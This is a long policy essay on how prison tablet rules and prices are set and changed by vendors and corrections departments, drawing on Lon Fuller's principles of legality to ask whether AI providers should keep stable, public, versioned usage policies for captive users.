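# Changing and unpublished rules on prison tablets, and what they suggest for AI usage policies

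## Prison tablets, AI usage policies and the people bound by them

Nearly every prison system in the United States has given people in custody tablets, or is preparing to. People use them to message their families, make phone calls, take courses and look up the law. A private company supplies the tablets, a corrections department decides what they may do, and the rules can change without notice to the people using them. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) models also write and revise rules about what people may do with their products. Someone who can easily switch to another product can treat a bad rule as a nuisance, but a person in prison usually can't switch, which makes the tablet a useful extreme case for considering how AI companies should publish and change their restrictions.

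### What a prison tablet does

A prison tablet runs a locked-down version of Android inside a clear, tamper-resistant case. It has no internet access and connects only to a closed network within the prison, over Wi-Fi or at a kiosk, according to *Tablet Programs in Corrections*, a brief from CJTTEC, a technology research centre funded by the US Justice Department. People use the tablet for e-messages (a paid and monitored form of email), phone and video calls, songs, films, games, e-books, school courses and a law library. Many prisons also use it to handle medical requests, orders from the prison shop and formal complaints, which officials call grievances. A person who loses the use of the tablet may therefore lose the easiest way to complain about that loss.

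The paperwork is usually free, and so are most courses, but much of the rest costs money. *Contracted Telecommunication and Electronic Media Services for Inmates in State Correctional Facilities* (Washington State Department of Corrections, 2025) listed prices of 5 cents a minute for phone calls, about 16 cents for an e-message, $4.95 for a half-hour video visit and up to $1.99 for a song.

What a tablet can do depends on its settings as much as on its hardware. The software lets an administrator (the corrections department or prison official in charge) approve applications and set access for a housing unit or for one person. Each such setting is a deployment restriction, meaning a limit on what a user can do with a system in a particular place, whether it is written into a policy or only built into the software. For example, people in federal Bureau of Prisons custody have been able to buy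 a tablet for around $120 since 2022, but officials blocked messaging and phone calls on it. In remarks to reporters, reprinted in Prison Legal News's *Pay-for-Play Tablets*, one former prisoner said they would never have bought the tablet if anyone had mentioned this beforehand.

Tablets spread quickly through prisons. Johnson (2024), in *"Free" Prison Tablets*, dates the first tablets for sale in prisons to around 2012, and the contracts that give each person a free one to 2017 and later. Wessler and Luna (2024), in *Prison Banned Books Week*, found that only 12 states had tablets in 2019. By September 2024, they counted 48 prison systems that had tablets or were introducing them, out of 52 (the fifty states, the District of Columbia and the federal system). The other four had not answered their requests for information. CJTTEC gives a lower figure, "more than 30" state departments as of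 2025, but Wessler and Luna name each system, and the supplier for all but three, so readers can check their count.

Securus, which owns the brand JPay, and ViaPath, formerly Global Tel Link (GTL), each supplied tablets to 19 of the 48 systems. They were already the two largest prison phone companies. Federal regulators have capped what such companies may charge for calls, but not for messages or media. Advocates who spoke to Karp (2025) for *Electronic Tablets Allow Inmates To Connect — With A Cost* see the move into tablets as a response to that regulation.

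People in prison generally want tablets. The law professor Nila Bala, who has criticised how vendors charge for them, told Karp that incarcerated people usually say they are glad to have one, and described the devices as a lifeline. Tablets also work during lockdowns, when people can't reach the wall phones. It is much less certain that they reduce reoffending, and CJTTEC calls the evidence on outcomes mixed. Even if they don't, it matters who writes the rules, because people in prison value the tablets.

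### Who signs the contract and who pays

The vendor's customer is the corrections department. The department picks one vendor, negotiates the terms and signs a contract, typically for three to five years with options to renew. People in prison and their families are not parties to the contract, though in many states they supply nearly all the money.

Under a contract Tennessee signed in May 2024, for example, ViaPath provides tablets "at no cost to the state" and recovers its costs through fees. Prison Legal News, citing the contract, reported that prisoners pay 5 cents a minute, or $3 an hour, to play a game, watch a film or type a message. Most prisoners in the system earn between 17 and 75 cents an hour. After the first year, the department collects 5% of the revenue from video calls and entertainment. It also takes almost 19% of phone revenue, with a guaranteed minimum of $2,225,000 a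 year. Tennessee joined a master agreement that an association of state purchasing officials runs for its members. The agreement bars states from allowing competing services into their facilities while the contract lasts.

Washington's department likewise pays its vendor nothing. Between July 2024 and June 2025, Securus took in $13.8 million there and paid the department $3.95 million of it, about 29%, in commission. Advocates argue that such payments give a department a reason to keep prices high and alternatives scarce. The department says the commission goes into a fund for activities that benefit incarcerated people. That is a better use than general revenue, but the fund still grows when prisoners and their families spend more.

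Some departments instead buy the tablets themselves, and others pay for basic services and leave users to pay for extras. California covers the cost of phone calls, and its contract with Securus is worth $189 million over four years, according to Prison Legal News' *Digital Tablet Shift Brings Added Cost, Lost Data to Prisoners in California*. Prisoners there still pay for messages and streaming. Public funding did not give them a say in the choice of provider, which seems to depend more here on who signs the contract than on who pays. The state awarded the contract in February 2025, after a court threw out the previous one with ViaPath. *Tablets and Telephones*, the corrections department's notice to families, says that once a prison has switched, families must use Securus too.

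Signing a contract does not give a department full control either. Officials told CJTTEC that vendors dictate many of the details of data collection and monitoring, and tend to standardise these decisions across all their contracts. Departments that pay nothing also have little financial leverage when service is poor. *More states are signing harmful "free prison tablet" contracts*, an older analysis of eight "no-cost" contracts by the advocacy group Prison Policy Initiative, found that many let the vendor change prices without the state's approval. Tennessee's contract requires the department to approve price increases in advance, but neither arrangement gives prisoners a say.

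Enforcement follows the same pattern. In Washington, Securus agreed to fix minor faults within 72 hours, but in 2025 it took 122 hours on average. It met its target for the most serious faults that year, after missing it badly the year before. People with faulty tablets can only report them and wait. The contract provides no fine for slow repairs and only requires Securus to write an improvement plan under the department's supervision.

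That person is a captive user, someone who cannot switch to another service or can do so only by giving up far more than the service is worth. A prisoner whose state has excluded every competitor is an extreme case. A family member outside has a phone and an email account, but is also captive, though only when trying to reach that prisoner.

### How an AI model reaches the people who use it

The AI models discussed here are programs that can answer questions, write text or code, and carry out tasks on a computer. A provider is a company that develops a model and supplies it to others. Providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish usage policies, also called acceptable use policies, which set out what people may and may not do with their products. These policies commonly forbid fraud, harassment and help with weapons, and may allow work in some fields, such as legal or medical advice,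 only under certain conditions.

Many people never deal with the provider because they use the model through a deployer, the organisation that makes it available to users, such as an app company, an employer, a school or a prison. A provider that runs its own chatbot is also the deployer. Other deployers must accept the provider's usage policy to get the model, and then add their own limits. A school might buy access to a model, instruct it to discuss only coursework, and block it after nine in the evening.

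Restrictions can be added at any point along this chain. The provider can train the model to refuse some requests, or run a separate filter over its inputs and outputs. The deployer can give the model instructions that the user does not see. A pupil whose question is refused can't tell from the refusal whether the provider's policy forbids it, the school forbids it, or a filter has misfired. A prisoner whose tablet lacks a function is in much the same position. The vendor, like the provider, has its own terms of service, and the corrections department, like the deployer, adds its own rules.

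The question is whether AI providers should have to keep to stable, public, versioned policies where users have little bargaining power. A stable policy does not change often or abruptly. A public policy is open to everyone it affects. In a versioned policy, every text has a number or date, earlier texts stay public, and changes are marked. A policy can meet one of these requirements without meeting the others. For example, a web page that its owner overwrites without notice is public but not versioned, and a company could number every draft of a policy that it changes each week.

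The argument for treating captive users separately is that they can't switch providers. When customers can leave, a provider that changes its rules carelessly loses business, and that threat partly substitutes for a legal duty. The threat is weak when users can't leave or someone else made the purchase. However, a provider may need to block a dangerous use within hours, and a very precise public rule can show people how to get around it. How far these concerns should limit the duty depends on exactly what it requires.

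### Five tests for a rule

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1964) gave an influential account of what makes rules fit to govern people. In *The Morality of Law*, he tells the story of Rex, a king who tries to make law and fails in eight ways, such as deciding each case as it comes, keeping his rules secret and changing them too often. Fuller draws a principle from each failure. Rules should be general, public, prospective (applying only to what people do afterwards), clear, consistent, possible to obey and reasonably constant, and officials should follow them. Fuller held that a total failure on any one of these leaves a ruler with no legal system at all, and that nobody can have a moral duty to obey a rule that its makers kept secret or "changed every minute".

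Five tests suit both the rules on prison tablets and the terms of AI usage policies. Three are based on Fuller's list, and the other two come from outside it.

1. Can the person bound by the rule read it? This is Fuller's principle of publicity, which he called promulgation. The summary in *Fuller's Ways to Fail to Make Law* (2008) preserves a useful detail: the ruler must at least make the rules available "to the affected party". A policy on a public website does not meet that standard for a reader with no internet access. The test also takes in Fuller's demand for clarity, since a text that its readers can't follow is of little use to them.

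2. Does the person hear of a change before it takes effect? Fuller supplies part of this. He objected to retroactive rules, and also to changes so frequent that people cannot plan around them, which is his principle of constancy. But a rule that takes effect the minute it appears is not retroactive, and it may be the only change in years. Asking for a notice period, a stretch of time between announcement and effect, goes a step beyond his list.

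3. Can the person see the earlier texts? Fuller has no such principle. The test is an addition, and it serves constancy: without the old versions, a user cannot show what changed or count how often it happened.

4. Does the rule-maker give a reason? This is the other addition. The legal philosopher Waldron, in *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure*, points out that Fuller's eight principles contain very little about procedure, and he puts a right to hear reasons on a separate list. His right concerns a tribunal's decision in one person's case, so applying it to a change in a general rule stretches it. Fuller would probably not have minded. In an earlier essay that Waldron quotes, he wrote that making people explain and justify their decisions will generally pull those decisions "toward goodness".

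5. Does practice match the text? Fuller called this congruence between official action and declared rule. With software it has an extra twist, because the program enforces the rule directly. A filter can block far more than the written policy forbids, and no official need ever have decided that it should.

Fuller's remaining principles (that rules be general, consistent and possible to follow) concern drafting rules more than announcing, changing and applying them, so they play a smaller part here.

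The tests measure the form of rules, not their content. *Fuller on Law and Morality* (2024), a set of Pomona College course notes, argues that a villain directing "evil henchmen" would need to follow Fuller's lessons as carefully as any just ruler. A department could ban all video calls and still pass every test, while a generous provider could fail them all. Fuller still thought that form had moral weight. In a passage that Waldron also quotes, he wrote that judging people by unpublished rules shows indifference to their "powers of self-determination".

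Fuller's principles may not apply to every restriction in this setting. *The Rule of Law* (2016), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that Fuller meant them for general rules that someone has enacted, and that he recognised other ways of running things, including "managerial direction". A vendor choosing which songs to sell seems to be making a managerial decision, and it would be odd to demand that it publish the history of its catalogue. But when a prison disciplines someone for misusing a tablet, or an AI provider closes an account for breaking its usage policy, the rule-maker is judging a person's conduct, and Fuller's principles apply with most of their force. Many restrictions fall in between. When an administrator switches off messaging for a whole prison, nobody is accused of anything, so promulgation in the strict sense is hardly the issue, but the people who relied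 on messaging still have reason to ask for a warning and an explanation.

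## How the rules on a prison tablet change

A restriction on a prison tablet can change in four ways. The vendor can amend its terms, the corrections department can issue a regulation or an order, staff can begin deciding individual cases differently, or a new contract can replace the whole system. How much prisoners can find out about a change, and how soon, depends mostly on which of these ways it was made.

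### The vendor amends its terms

Around 2016, Securus's website carried general terms that applied to anyone who used its products, including prisoners. The Prison Policy Initiative kept a copy. Securus could change the terms "without notice other than posting the amended terms on our website". Changes took effect as soon as they were posted, and continued use of the website counted as consent. Securus could also change its products without notice and close an account for any reason. A dissatisfied user's only remedy was to stop using the website or the service.

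Anyone who has accepted a phone app's terms has probably agreed to something similar. But these terms made little sense for prisoners, who could not open the website to read the new text. Read literally, the consent clause did not apply to people who never visited the website, and the remedy was also useless to captive users.

Securus had separate terms for electronic messages, with much the same clause on changes. In them, Securus described use of the service as "a privilege, not a right" and reserved the sole right to interpret what counted as acceptable use. The terms were unclear about whether prisoners were parties to them. The definition of a "User" included a detainee, but "You" meant the person agreeing to the terms, and only friends and family could open an account. On one reading, the agreement bound prisoners although only their friends and family had accepted it. Both sets of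 terms made an exception where the law required advance notice of changes.

These texts are about ten years old, and Securus may have rewritten them since. ViaPath's terms may also differ. The texts are evidence of the power a large vendor once reserved for itself, but not of how often it used that power.

A nearly identical sentence appears in Securus' *Terms and Conditions*, the company's current service agreement, but there it covers repairs and technical support, and the customer is the prison or jail. A corrections department can read a website, phone its account manager and bargain when the contract comes up for renewal. The same web page includes a licence for agencies to use software that analyses voice recordings. The software's maker may add or remove features without notice, but it promises "reasonable prior notice" of upgrades that significantly affect the user interface, and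 it can amend the licence only by a written agreement that the user acknowledges. A company that can notify agencies of interface changes could presumably notify prisoners of rule changes too.

### The department issues an order

Departments vary widely in how formally they change tablet rules. California's corrections department, CDCR, used a full public rulemaking. Its *Notice of Change to Regulations* (2025), published on 19 September, marked every addition and deletion in the proposed text, summarised the department's reasons, and invited comments from anyone until a hearing on 6 November. Each prison had to post the notice within five days of receiving it. Staff also had to show it to people in restricted housing who could not reach the posted copies, and send it to the prisoners' law libraries and advisory councils.

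The final version, in CDCR's *Text of Adopted Regulations* (2026), requires prisoners to sign a user agreement before they receive a free tablet. They may not send obscene messages, engage in sexual conduct on a video call, or tamper with the feature that blurs the background. A breach can lead to discipline and suspension from using the tablet.

Even under this careful procedure, prisoners had perhaps only a day with the rule's final wording, though they had more than six months' warning that a rule was coming. The final text is dated 2 April 2026, and CDCR's *Recently Adopted Department Regulations* lists 3 April as the day it took effect. The ban on obscene messages also relies on an existing definition of obscenity, which a prisoners' rights group had already criticized as too vague in LSPC's *Public Comments re NCR 23-12 Mail Processing* (2023), when the department was revising its mail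 rules.

The regulation also leaves calling times to "local procedures". CDCR's *Quarterly Minutes* (2026) record that families' representatives asked for a standard statewide tablet schedule. The department replied that it was no longer pursuing one and that each prison would set its own hours for phone calls and messages. That local schedule may matter more than the regulation to someone who wants to call home in the evening, and a warden can presumably change it without a hearing, a comment period or a marked-up text.

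In a much older dispute in Washington State, whether prisoners could have computers depended largely on who was in charge. In 1986 the state reformatory at Monroe began letting prisoners buy computers and keep them in their cells. Larry Kincheloe became the state's director of prisons in 1989, and banning the computers was one of his first acts, according to *Computerless in Alaska* in Prison Legal News.

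Officials gave a security reason, but accounts of it conflict. Sowa reported in *Computers Ok In Class, But Not Allowed In Cells* that the state claimed some prisoners were hiding escape plans on floppy disks. Eiger, Migineishvili and colleagues (2026) write in *The System Will Choose Security Over Humanity Every Time* that the director called the programme a "security issue" but acknowledged under oath that it had produced no threat. They rely partly on Paul Wright, who had one of the Monroe computers and was hardly neutral. Even Wright concedes in *Washington Prisoners Lose Computers, Again* that there was one problem in those years, involving a prisoner who had hidden something.

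Prisoners challenged the ban in court and lost. A new director lifted it after Kincheloe left, and the first computers returned to cells in December 1993, according to Prison Legal News' *From the Editor*. They had no modems or games, and prisoners could not keep floppy disks in their cells. The department called the scheme a pilot project, and Prison Legal News complained in *New Jersey Takes Computers* that this let officials end it whenever they liked. Officials soon ended it. In October 1996 the Washington Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers asked the department to reconsider in *Personal Computer Usage by DOC Prisoners* (1996), but by December Wright reported that the computers were gone again. The department had reversed itself three times in ten years, and at least two of those reversals followed a change of director.

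Washington's officials took devices away again in 2024, this time laptops used by about 1,200 students in its prisons. Eiger and colleagues call the security concerns behind that decision amorphous, but a Prison Legal News headline attributes the decision to the discovery of one of the laptops on eBay.

The federal Bureau of Prisons removed functions from the tablets it has sold since 2022 before anyone had bought one. Gregory Marcinski, who is incarcerated at the federal prison in Otisville, New York, described the tablets for the Prison Journalism Project. The supplier advertised Khan Academy lessons and tens of thousands of free e-books, but Marcinski found neither at Otisville. The cameras, speakers, alarm clock and battery-saver settings did not work. The prison cited "safety and security" for the missing hardware features. When the Prison Journalism Project asked for details, the bureau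 said only that the device's functions met its security requirements.

Others had trouble getting an explanation too. In March 2024, Caplan filed a freedom-of-information request (*Keefe Tablet Communications*, 2024) for the bureau's guidelines on tablet messaging and any reasoning behind the decision to block it. Two months later, a spokesperson told WIRED that there were no plans to enable messaging, according to Prison Legal News. So a buyer could discover that a function was missing, but not what rule excluded it or what would have to change for the bureau to allow it. A security reason is also harder to guess for some disabled functions, such as the alarm clock, than for the camera.

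### Staff decide case by case

Decisions can also change while the written rule stays the same. Under Securus's 2016 messaging terms, facility staff read every message before delivering it. They had to notify the sender if they rejected a message from outside, but the terms did not require them to notify a prisoner whose reply they withheld.

Eiger and colleagues interviewed 12 formerly incarcerated people and 5 relatives about the devices they had used. One formerly incarcerated participant said that when two people sent the same image to different recipients, one copy arrived the same day and staff rejected the other. A relative recalled that staff had rejected as obscene a short email asking a husband to call. An officer refused one participant's legal papers because there was "too much text to review". Some participants said that nobody told them when staff had stopped a message, so they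 waited for replies to messages that had never left the prison.

The study was small, its participants came from one part of Washington State and often knew one another, and the researchers did not interview staff. Some of those rejections may have had good reasons, but a sender who is never given the reason can't know whether the rule became stricter or the rejection was a mistake.

Some discretion is unavoidable, since no list can cover everything that people might send into a prison. California's regulation bars outside contacts from sending sexually explicit images, a fairly definite category, and anything "reasonably deemed to be a threat to legitimate penological interests". A prison could become much stricter under that second phrase without changing the regulation. Staff also have discretion over the tablet itself. Prison Legal News explains that officials treat a tablet as a privilege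 and can take it away as punishment for breaking a rule unrelated to tablets.

### A new contract replaces the system

A new contract can change the device, the prices, the applications and the vendor's terms at once. In the largest recent example, the Federal Bureau of Prisons (2026) announced a contract on 8 July 2026 to make tablets available to everyone in its custody, more than 153,000 people according to ABC News' *Federal inmates could soon have their own tablets in prison* (2026). The tablets will have messaging and video services, which the earlier devices lacked. People will also use them for shop orders, request forms and programme registration, which have depended on paper.

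The bureau said it would introduce the tablets in phases but gave no dates. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, noted that the bureau also did not disclose the winning company or the value of the contract.

HigherGov's *Federal Bureau of Prisons Inmate Tablet Implementation Initiative* reproduces the bureau's request for bids, which covers four years and about 120 prisons. The bureau asks bidders for prices per message, per minute of calling and per printed page, and for subscriptions to music, films and games. In late March it amended the request to forbid vendors to "restrict or limit data access to non-revenue generating applications", and said it would deduct money from any that did. Officials evidently foresaw that a vendor might neglect the free applications in favour of those that earn money. The term is a useful protection for prisoners, but only if the bureau notices breaches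 and acts on them. The same amendment added a Justice Department clause on large language models, the technology behind AI chatbots.

The companies bidding for this work received far better notice than prisoners usually do. Between January and March, the bureau issued five numbered amendments, extended the deadline, promised answers to written questions and offered site visits. Its July announcement did not explain how prisoners would hear about later changes to what the tablets can do.

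State departments have given the public more warning when they switch tablet vendors. In *DOC Switching Tablet Vendors* (2024), dated 15 February, the Wisconsin Department of Corrections named the first three prisons that would get new tablets in March and promised to post further schedules online. Virginia's department briefed families in April 2026 on a switch it expected to finish by mid-June, using slides titled *VADOC Tablet/Telephone Transition Update* (2026). Families can pass such notices on, but prisoners need to be notified directly.

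### Idaho's numbered memos

During 2025, Idaho's contractor, IC Solutions, replaced JPay tablets with ViaPath ones, and the Idaho Department of Correction sent prisoners a series of numbered and dated memos about the change. The department also published the memos online as *Resident Communications Updates* (2025).

The memos do well on the first of the five tests, whether the people affected can read the rule. They are short and plain and deal with practical questions. Memo 25, for instance, explains that a prisoner who moves to another facility must leave the tablet behind but takes the charging cord.

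Prisoners got varying amounts of advance notice. They knew by Memo 7, on 19 March, that JPay was being phased out, seven months before its services ended, but they learned the exact dates much later. The first site inside Idaho got five days' notice of its switch, in Memo 20. On Thursday 16 October, the department announced in Memo 29 that JPay services would end the following Monday. It would transfer unused media funds automatically, but it told anyone with stamps, the prepaid credits for messages, to use them before then. Prisoners got no advance notice that sales of JPay tablets would stop, because the department announced it in July, in Memo 17, after sales had already ended.

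The numbering makes it easy to trace what happened, including the delays. In March the department expected the first ViaPath tablets in a little over a month. In July it reported that the Idaho rollout was still on hold, with no new date. The first switch in the state came in August.

But a series of memos is harder to follow than a versioned policy. To find out how much money a prisoner may transfer each month, a reader has to find Memo 24, which raises the limit from $80 to $150, and then check that no later memo changed it again. Idaho has recorded changes more clearly elsewhere. The Idaho Department of Correction's *Telephones and Electronic Communications* (2016), a public operating procedure, has a version number, a control number and a summary of each revision. Anyone comparing version 6.0 with the previous version could see at once that the department had added a section on censored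 electronic content.

The department explained little in its memos. It told prisoners that IC Solutions was moving its contract from JPay to ViaPath, but not why. It attributed the delays to "a few more things to work out". It did explain that JPay tablet sales ended because the companies could not find enough tablets to fill the orders.

The department admitted its delays as they happened and reported in October that every resident had access to a tablet. This is the department's own account of whether practice matched the text, and prisoners might describe it differently. The web page that introduces the memos also has a notice that the rollout is paused. The notice contradicts Memo 29 and is probably left over from the summer.

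Idaho's example is encouraging because the department kept this up through a long and troublesome switch, and the memos can't have taken much effort to write. However, they covered only one project, and the weekly series ended with Memo 29. The department did not promise the same treatment for a later price rise or the removal of a function.

### The case for acting without warning

Administrators have serious reasons to act fast and explain little. Federal prosecutors have charged Nathaniel Diaz, a California prisoner, with exploiting a child from prison. Hoodline's *Avenal Prison Tablet Scandal Puts Newsom's $189 Million Tech Gamble* (2026) reports that the indictment alleges he used a state tablet, prison phones and ViaPath messaging to contact the child between July and November 2024, while serving a sentence for abusing the same child. Fox News' *California death row inmates watching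 porn on taxpayer-funded tablets, evading security controls* adds that he allegedly made thousands of calls and threatened the victim. If the allegations are true, each extra day of access put the child at risk. Nobody would want a prison to give notice before cutting off a prisoner in such a case.

A threat can also affect a whole system. On 8 March 2024 South Dakota suspended calls, texts and messages on its prison tablets while investigators looked into a security problem. According to Prison Legal News, one prisoner told reporters that someone inside had reportedly hacked the vendor's system and threatened staff. Officials elsewhere worry that people will modify tablets to reach the open internet, and then commit fraud, arrange smuggling or harass victims. If a department announces a fix for a loophole a month in advance, people have a month to exploit the loophole.

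These are good grounds for an emergency change, a restriction that takes effect at once because waiting would cause harm and is explained afterwards. They are much weaker grounds for never giving reasons. Without revealing how a breach worked, a department can tell people that it has suspended messaging to investigate the breach and roughly when it will review the decision. The need for speed also doesn't explain why the Bureau of Prisons would not discuss the reasons for its tablets' limits nearly two years after the tablets went on sale.

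In May 2026 California's tablets became the subject of a national dispute. On 13 May the magazine City Journal reported that death row prisoners were using them to watch pornography and hold sexually explicit conversations (summarised in IBTimes UK's *Investigation Reveals California Death Row Inmates Use Free State-Funded Tablets*). Less than two weeks later the leaders of a congressional oversight committee wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom about the Diaz case, asking for monitoring logs and other records.

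CDCR had proposed the state's ban on sexual content the previous September, and the ban took effect almost six weeks before the City Journal story, so it was not a response to the story. The committee asked for documents but did not impose a new restriction. If the press reports are right, the immediate problem was enforcement, because prisoners were receiving material that the rules already prohibited. CDCR had justified its regulation partly on safety grounds and still put it through more than six months of public process. Departments may need to skip that process in an emergency, but California's experience suggests that they can follow it for many ordinary security rules.

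## What the changes did to people in prison and their families

Changes to prison tablets can affect the people who use them in three ways. Staff may apply a different rule and reject a message they would have delivered a month earlier. A function may disappear, such as the ability to write to anyone with an email address. People may also face higher prices or lose property, such as songs and photographs that aren't transferred to a new vendor's tablet.

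The evidence is strongest for lost property and higher prices, because contracts, price lists and departments' announcements record them. It is weaker for removed tablet functions. The evidence for changed rules comes almost entirely from the memories of former prisoners and their relatives. This limits the comparison with AI usage policies, which consist mostly of rules.

### Living with unexplained rules

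Eiger and colleagues, at the University of Washington, spoke to their 17 participants in four focus groups and five individual interviews, each lasting about an hour. All the participants were familiar with prisons in the Puget Sound region around Seattle. The researchers asked which devices people had used, what worried them about privacy, and how the prison's practices had affected their relationships.

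All the participants described censorship as widespread, and much of it made no sense to them. Besides the image that staff delivered to one person and refused to another, participants described a picture of that year's clemency list, taken from the attorney general's website, that staff rejected as "third-party information". One participant said that officials had cut off the participant's communication with family. The participant sent complaints, then learned that they couldn't appeal, and remembered being afraid that their sons would forget them.

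For some, the effects continued after release. One former prisoner caught themselves monitoring their own web searches and was afraid to join social media: "what if I'm not allowed on here?" In prison, when an email got no answer, they had wondered whether they had written something wrong or the system had malfunctioned. Others described resignation. A participant who had tried to get a problem fixed said that nobody was ever accountable. Another called the gratitude people feel when a bad service briefly works "technology Stockholm syndrome."

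These interviews are better evidence that staff applied rules inconsistently than that the rules changed. Two people can get different answers about the same picture even when the rule hasn't changed. To protect participants' privacy, the researchers also didn't record when anyone had been in prison, so nobody can match a complaint to the rules in force at the time.

The study has one fairly clear report of a function being removed. A former prisoner said people inside could once email anyone whose address they knew, but Securus had ended this and people outside could no longer start a conversation. But the study lists this participant as a user of JPay and the shared kiosks, not the later Securus tablets, so the account may be second-hand.

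The researchers found participants through advocacy organisations and then through those participants' acquaintances, a method called snowball sampling. It helps reach people who are hard to find, but they tend to think alike, and those with a grievance may have been keener to talk. The researchers didn't interview prison staff or vendors, and they left out people still in prison to avoid putting them at risk. They say the findings should not be generalised beyond the region. The interviews can show that these things happen to people, but not how often.

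Eiger and colleagues recommend that prisons tell people whether and why staff stopped a message, and that they write clear guidelines on forbidden language. They don't insist that prisons publish the list of words that trigger a rejection, because they accept that staff would worry about people getting around it. This seems a sensible compromise. Giving reasons would not be a large change, since Securus's older terms already required staff to notify an outside sender of a rejection.

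They also want the public to be able to comment before a department chooses a vendor, and they want contracts to take account of the views of prisoners and their families. Prisons and their contractors would have to publish privacy impact assessments, like those federal agencies already complete when they collect personal data, but covering financial and social harms too. They recommend making the technology free or affordable, teaching staff what it can and can't do, and testing officials' claim that censorship prevents harm. A comment period would improve the original deal but would not, by itself, ensure that people were told when the vendor or department later changed it.

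### What a message a day costs

All 17 participants brought up prices without prompting. One recalled paying 50 cents to send a message, or about $15 a month for one message a day. The same person thought prison jobs paid 18 to 21 cents an hour, so earning $15 would take about 71 to 83 hours.

Those figures came from memory, and 50 cents is about three times the price Washington's corrections department listed in 2025. At the listed price of 16 cents, one short message a day costs $4.80 a month. Earning that takes 23 to 27 hours at the same wages, which is still more than half a working week.

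Families often pay instead, and they may have to send more than the message costs. Another participant said that deductions from money sent into prison rose from 35% to 55% within a couple of years. At 55%, a family would have to send about $33 to give the prisoner $15 to spend. Eiger and colleagues blame both Securus's fees and the department's deductions for the burden on families.

### Tennessee

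Changes of vendor are better documented. In four of the five states considered here, the contract has moved between Securus, or its JPay brand, and ViaPath, and the fifth, Missouri, is negotiating such a move. JPay generally sold each song or game for a one-time price, whereas ViaPath mostly charges for access.

Michelle Shoemaker and Linda Whitaker live in a Tennessee women's prison where JPay began supplying tablets around 2016. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2026) alleges that on 11 March 2025 the department told a council of prisoners that it would replace every JPay tablet with a ViaPath one, and promised some kind of credit for what they would lose. Staff collected the old tablets 20 days later. The new ones came without anyone's music, games, emails or photographs, and the prisoners never received the credit.

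Shoemaker had spent more than $1,000 on songs and games. The tablet also held messages from three relatives who had died, including the last words Shoemaker's mother wrote to her.

Both women say they never had a proper chance to read JPay's terms. When each first connected a tablet to the prison's kiosk, a long message appeared, but their kiosk time ran out before they could finish reading it. Staff refused to print it, and neither woman saw it again. If their account is accurate, the terms failed a basic requirement of any rule, that the people bound by it can read it. Hundreds of other women filed grievances about the lost content. The department combined the grievances into one and denied it.

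Under the old arrangement, a song cost Shoemaker about $1.75. The women say that ViaPath charges 3 to 5 cents a minute for entertainment, so $1.75 buys 35 to 58 minutes. A person who wants to hear a song only a few times is better off. But two hours of music a day would cost $3.60 to $6, which would take most Tennessee prisoners nearly five hours or more to earn.

The women argue that the state took their property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids, and violated their right to due process. They want a court to order the department to restore the content or give credits. One difficulty is that they call the content property but also describe what they bought as a "non-exclusive, non-transferable right to use" it. The state's lawyers asked the court to screen the case, a check on prisoners' lawsuits that can come before the defendant has to answer.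 Clearinghouse's *Shoemaker v. Strada* (2026), a case summary with the court's docket, records that the judge granted the request in part on 16 July and deferred the rest. The docket showed no answer to the allegations when the site last updated it in November.

Replacement tablets bring new problems. Filter's *No Real Security*, written from inside another ViaPath rollout in Tennessee, describes a list of faults posted in a housing unit of 128 people. The list recorded 18 chargers that didn't work and six tablets that wouldn't turn on. Thirteen families couldn't add money to the tablet accounts, and nine couldn't open an account at all.

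### Virginia

In February, Virginia's corrections department announced that it had launched ViaPath tablets at four pilot prisons (VADOC, 2026). It listed the new services but did not mention the music and messages people already had on JPay. By 22 April the new tablets had reached 14 facilities, and the department told families it was still "finalizing" an agreement with JPay to transfer people's music, messages and photographs. The transfer would take six weeks from the day JPay signed, and games could not be transferred.

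The department had therefore replaced thousands of people's tablets before securing their files, which left it relying on the cooperation of a company that had just lost the contract.

Shebri Dillon, who is in a Virginia women's prison, told Quandt (2026) that staff took the tablets without warning in May and issued new ones the next day. Her account appears in *Incarcerated People Lose Treasured Media When Prisons Change Tablet Contracts*, which the news site The Appeal published jointly with Truthout. Fewer than half of her photographs reached the new tablet. By June more than 700 songs were also missing, most of which had cost $1.99. That is roughly $1,400 of music, or more than 3,000 hours of work at 45 cents an hour, the top of the range Dillon gave for most prison jobs. The department's April slides included a date for each remaining prison, so families at the briefing may have had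 a warning that Dillon did not get.

According to WVTF's *New technology in Virginia prisons prompts celebration and concerns* (2026), messages cost 20 cents each, and a new length limit meant that a person might need three messages where one had been enough. The three would cost 60 cents. A limit like this both reduces what the tablet can do and raises the price of a longer message, and a price list would not show this.

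### New Jersey

New Jersey's corrections department announced its switch from JPay to ViaPath in March 2024. More than a year later, Shakeil Price, who is serving a life sentence, wrote in *When New Jersey Switches Prison Tablet Companies* that prisoners still did not know what ViaPath would charge for streaming. Price called the original memo vague. Representatives from each wing took questions to the administration and mostly came back with a promise of answers later.

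Price had bought over 3,000 songs for about $6,000. Price's job as a teacher's assistant paid $5 a day, so the songs cost about 1,200 days' pay. Price expected to have to mail the old tablet home or let the prison dispose of it, and to lose videos of a grandchild's first steps. The department told the Marshall Project, which published the essay, that it was still reviewing ViaPath's services and would tell prisoners about updates when they became available. A year's notice is long by prison standards, but prisoners could do little to prepare until they knew the terms.

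Clarence Artis, in a nearby cell, was happy to give up an old tablet in return for video calls from his cell. "Sometimes you have to give up something to get something," he told Price. Price accepted that the switch would matter much less to someone who had only a hundred songs or was nearing release. The switch has since gone ahead, and The Appeal reports that people now pay by the minute for games, films and music they could once buy outright.

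### California

California changed vendors in the other direction, from ViaPath to Securus, under the $189 million contract. CDCR warned people that their photographs, messages and purchased media would not move to the new tablets. By 9 November 2026, 16 prisons had switched and 14 had not, which gave people in those 14 more time to prepare.

CalMatters reports that ViaPath offered no way to save files elsewhere. People could only keep their messages and photographs by paying to print them before the switch, and they could not print videos. Colour prints cost 25 cents a page on the old system. Printing 300 photographs would cost $75, which is about 100 hours' pay at 74 cents an hour, and most prisoners earn less.

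Some prices fell and others rose. According to CDCR's comparison, the price of a message fell from 5 cents to 3, and a video call from 16 cents a minute to 10. However, internet radio was free on ViaPath and costs $5.49 a month on Securus, and games went from free to 99 cents. A person who wanted to keep the radio would have to send about 275 paid messages a month for the savings on messages to cover the radio fee. Bianca Tylek, who founded Worth Rises, a group that campaigns against prison profiteering, told CalMatters that the contract was still "probably one of the best" for communication.

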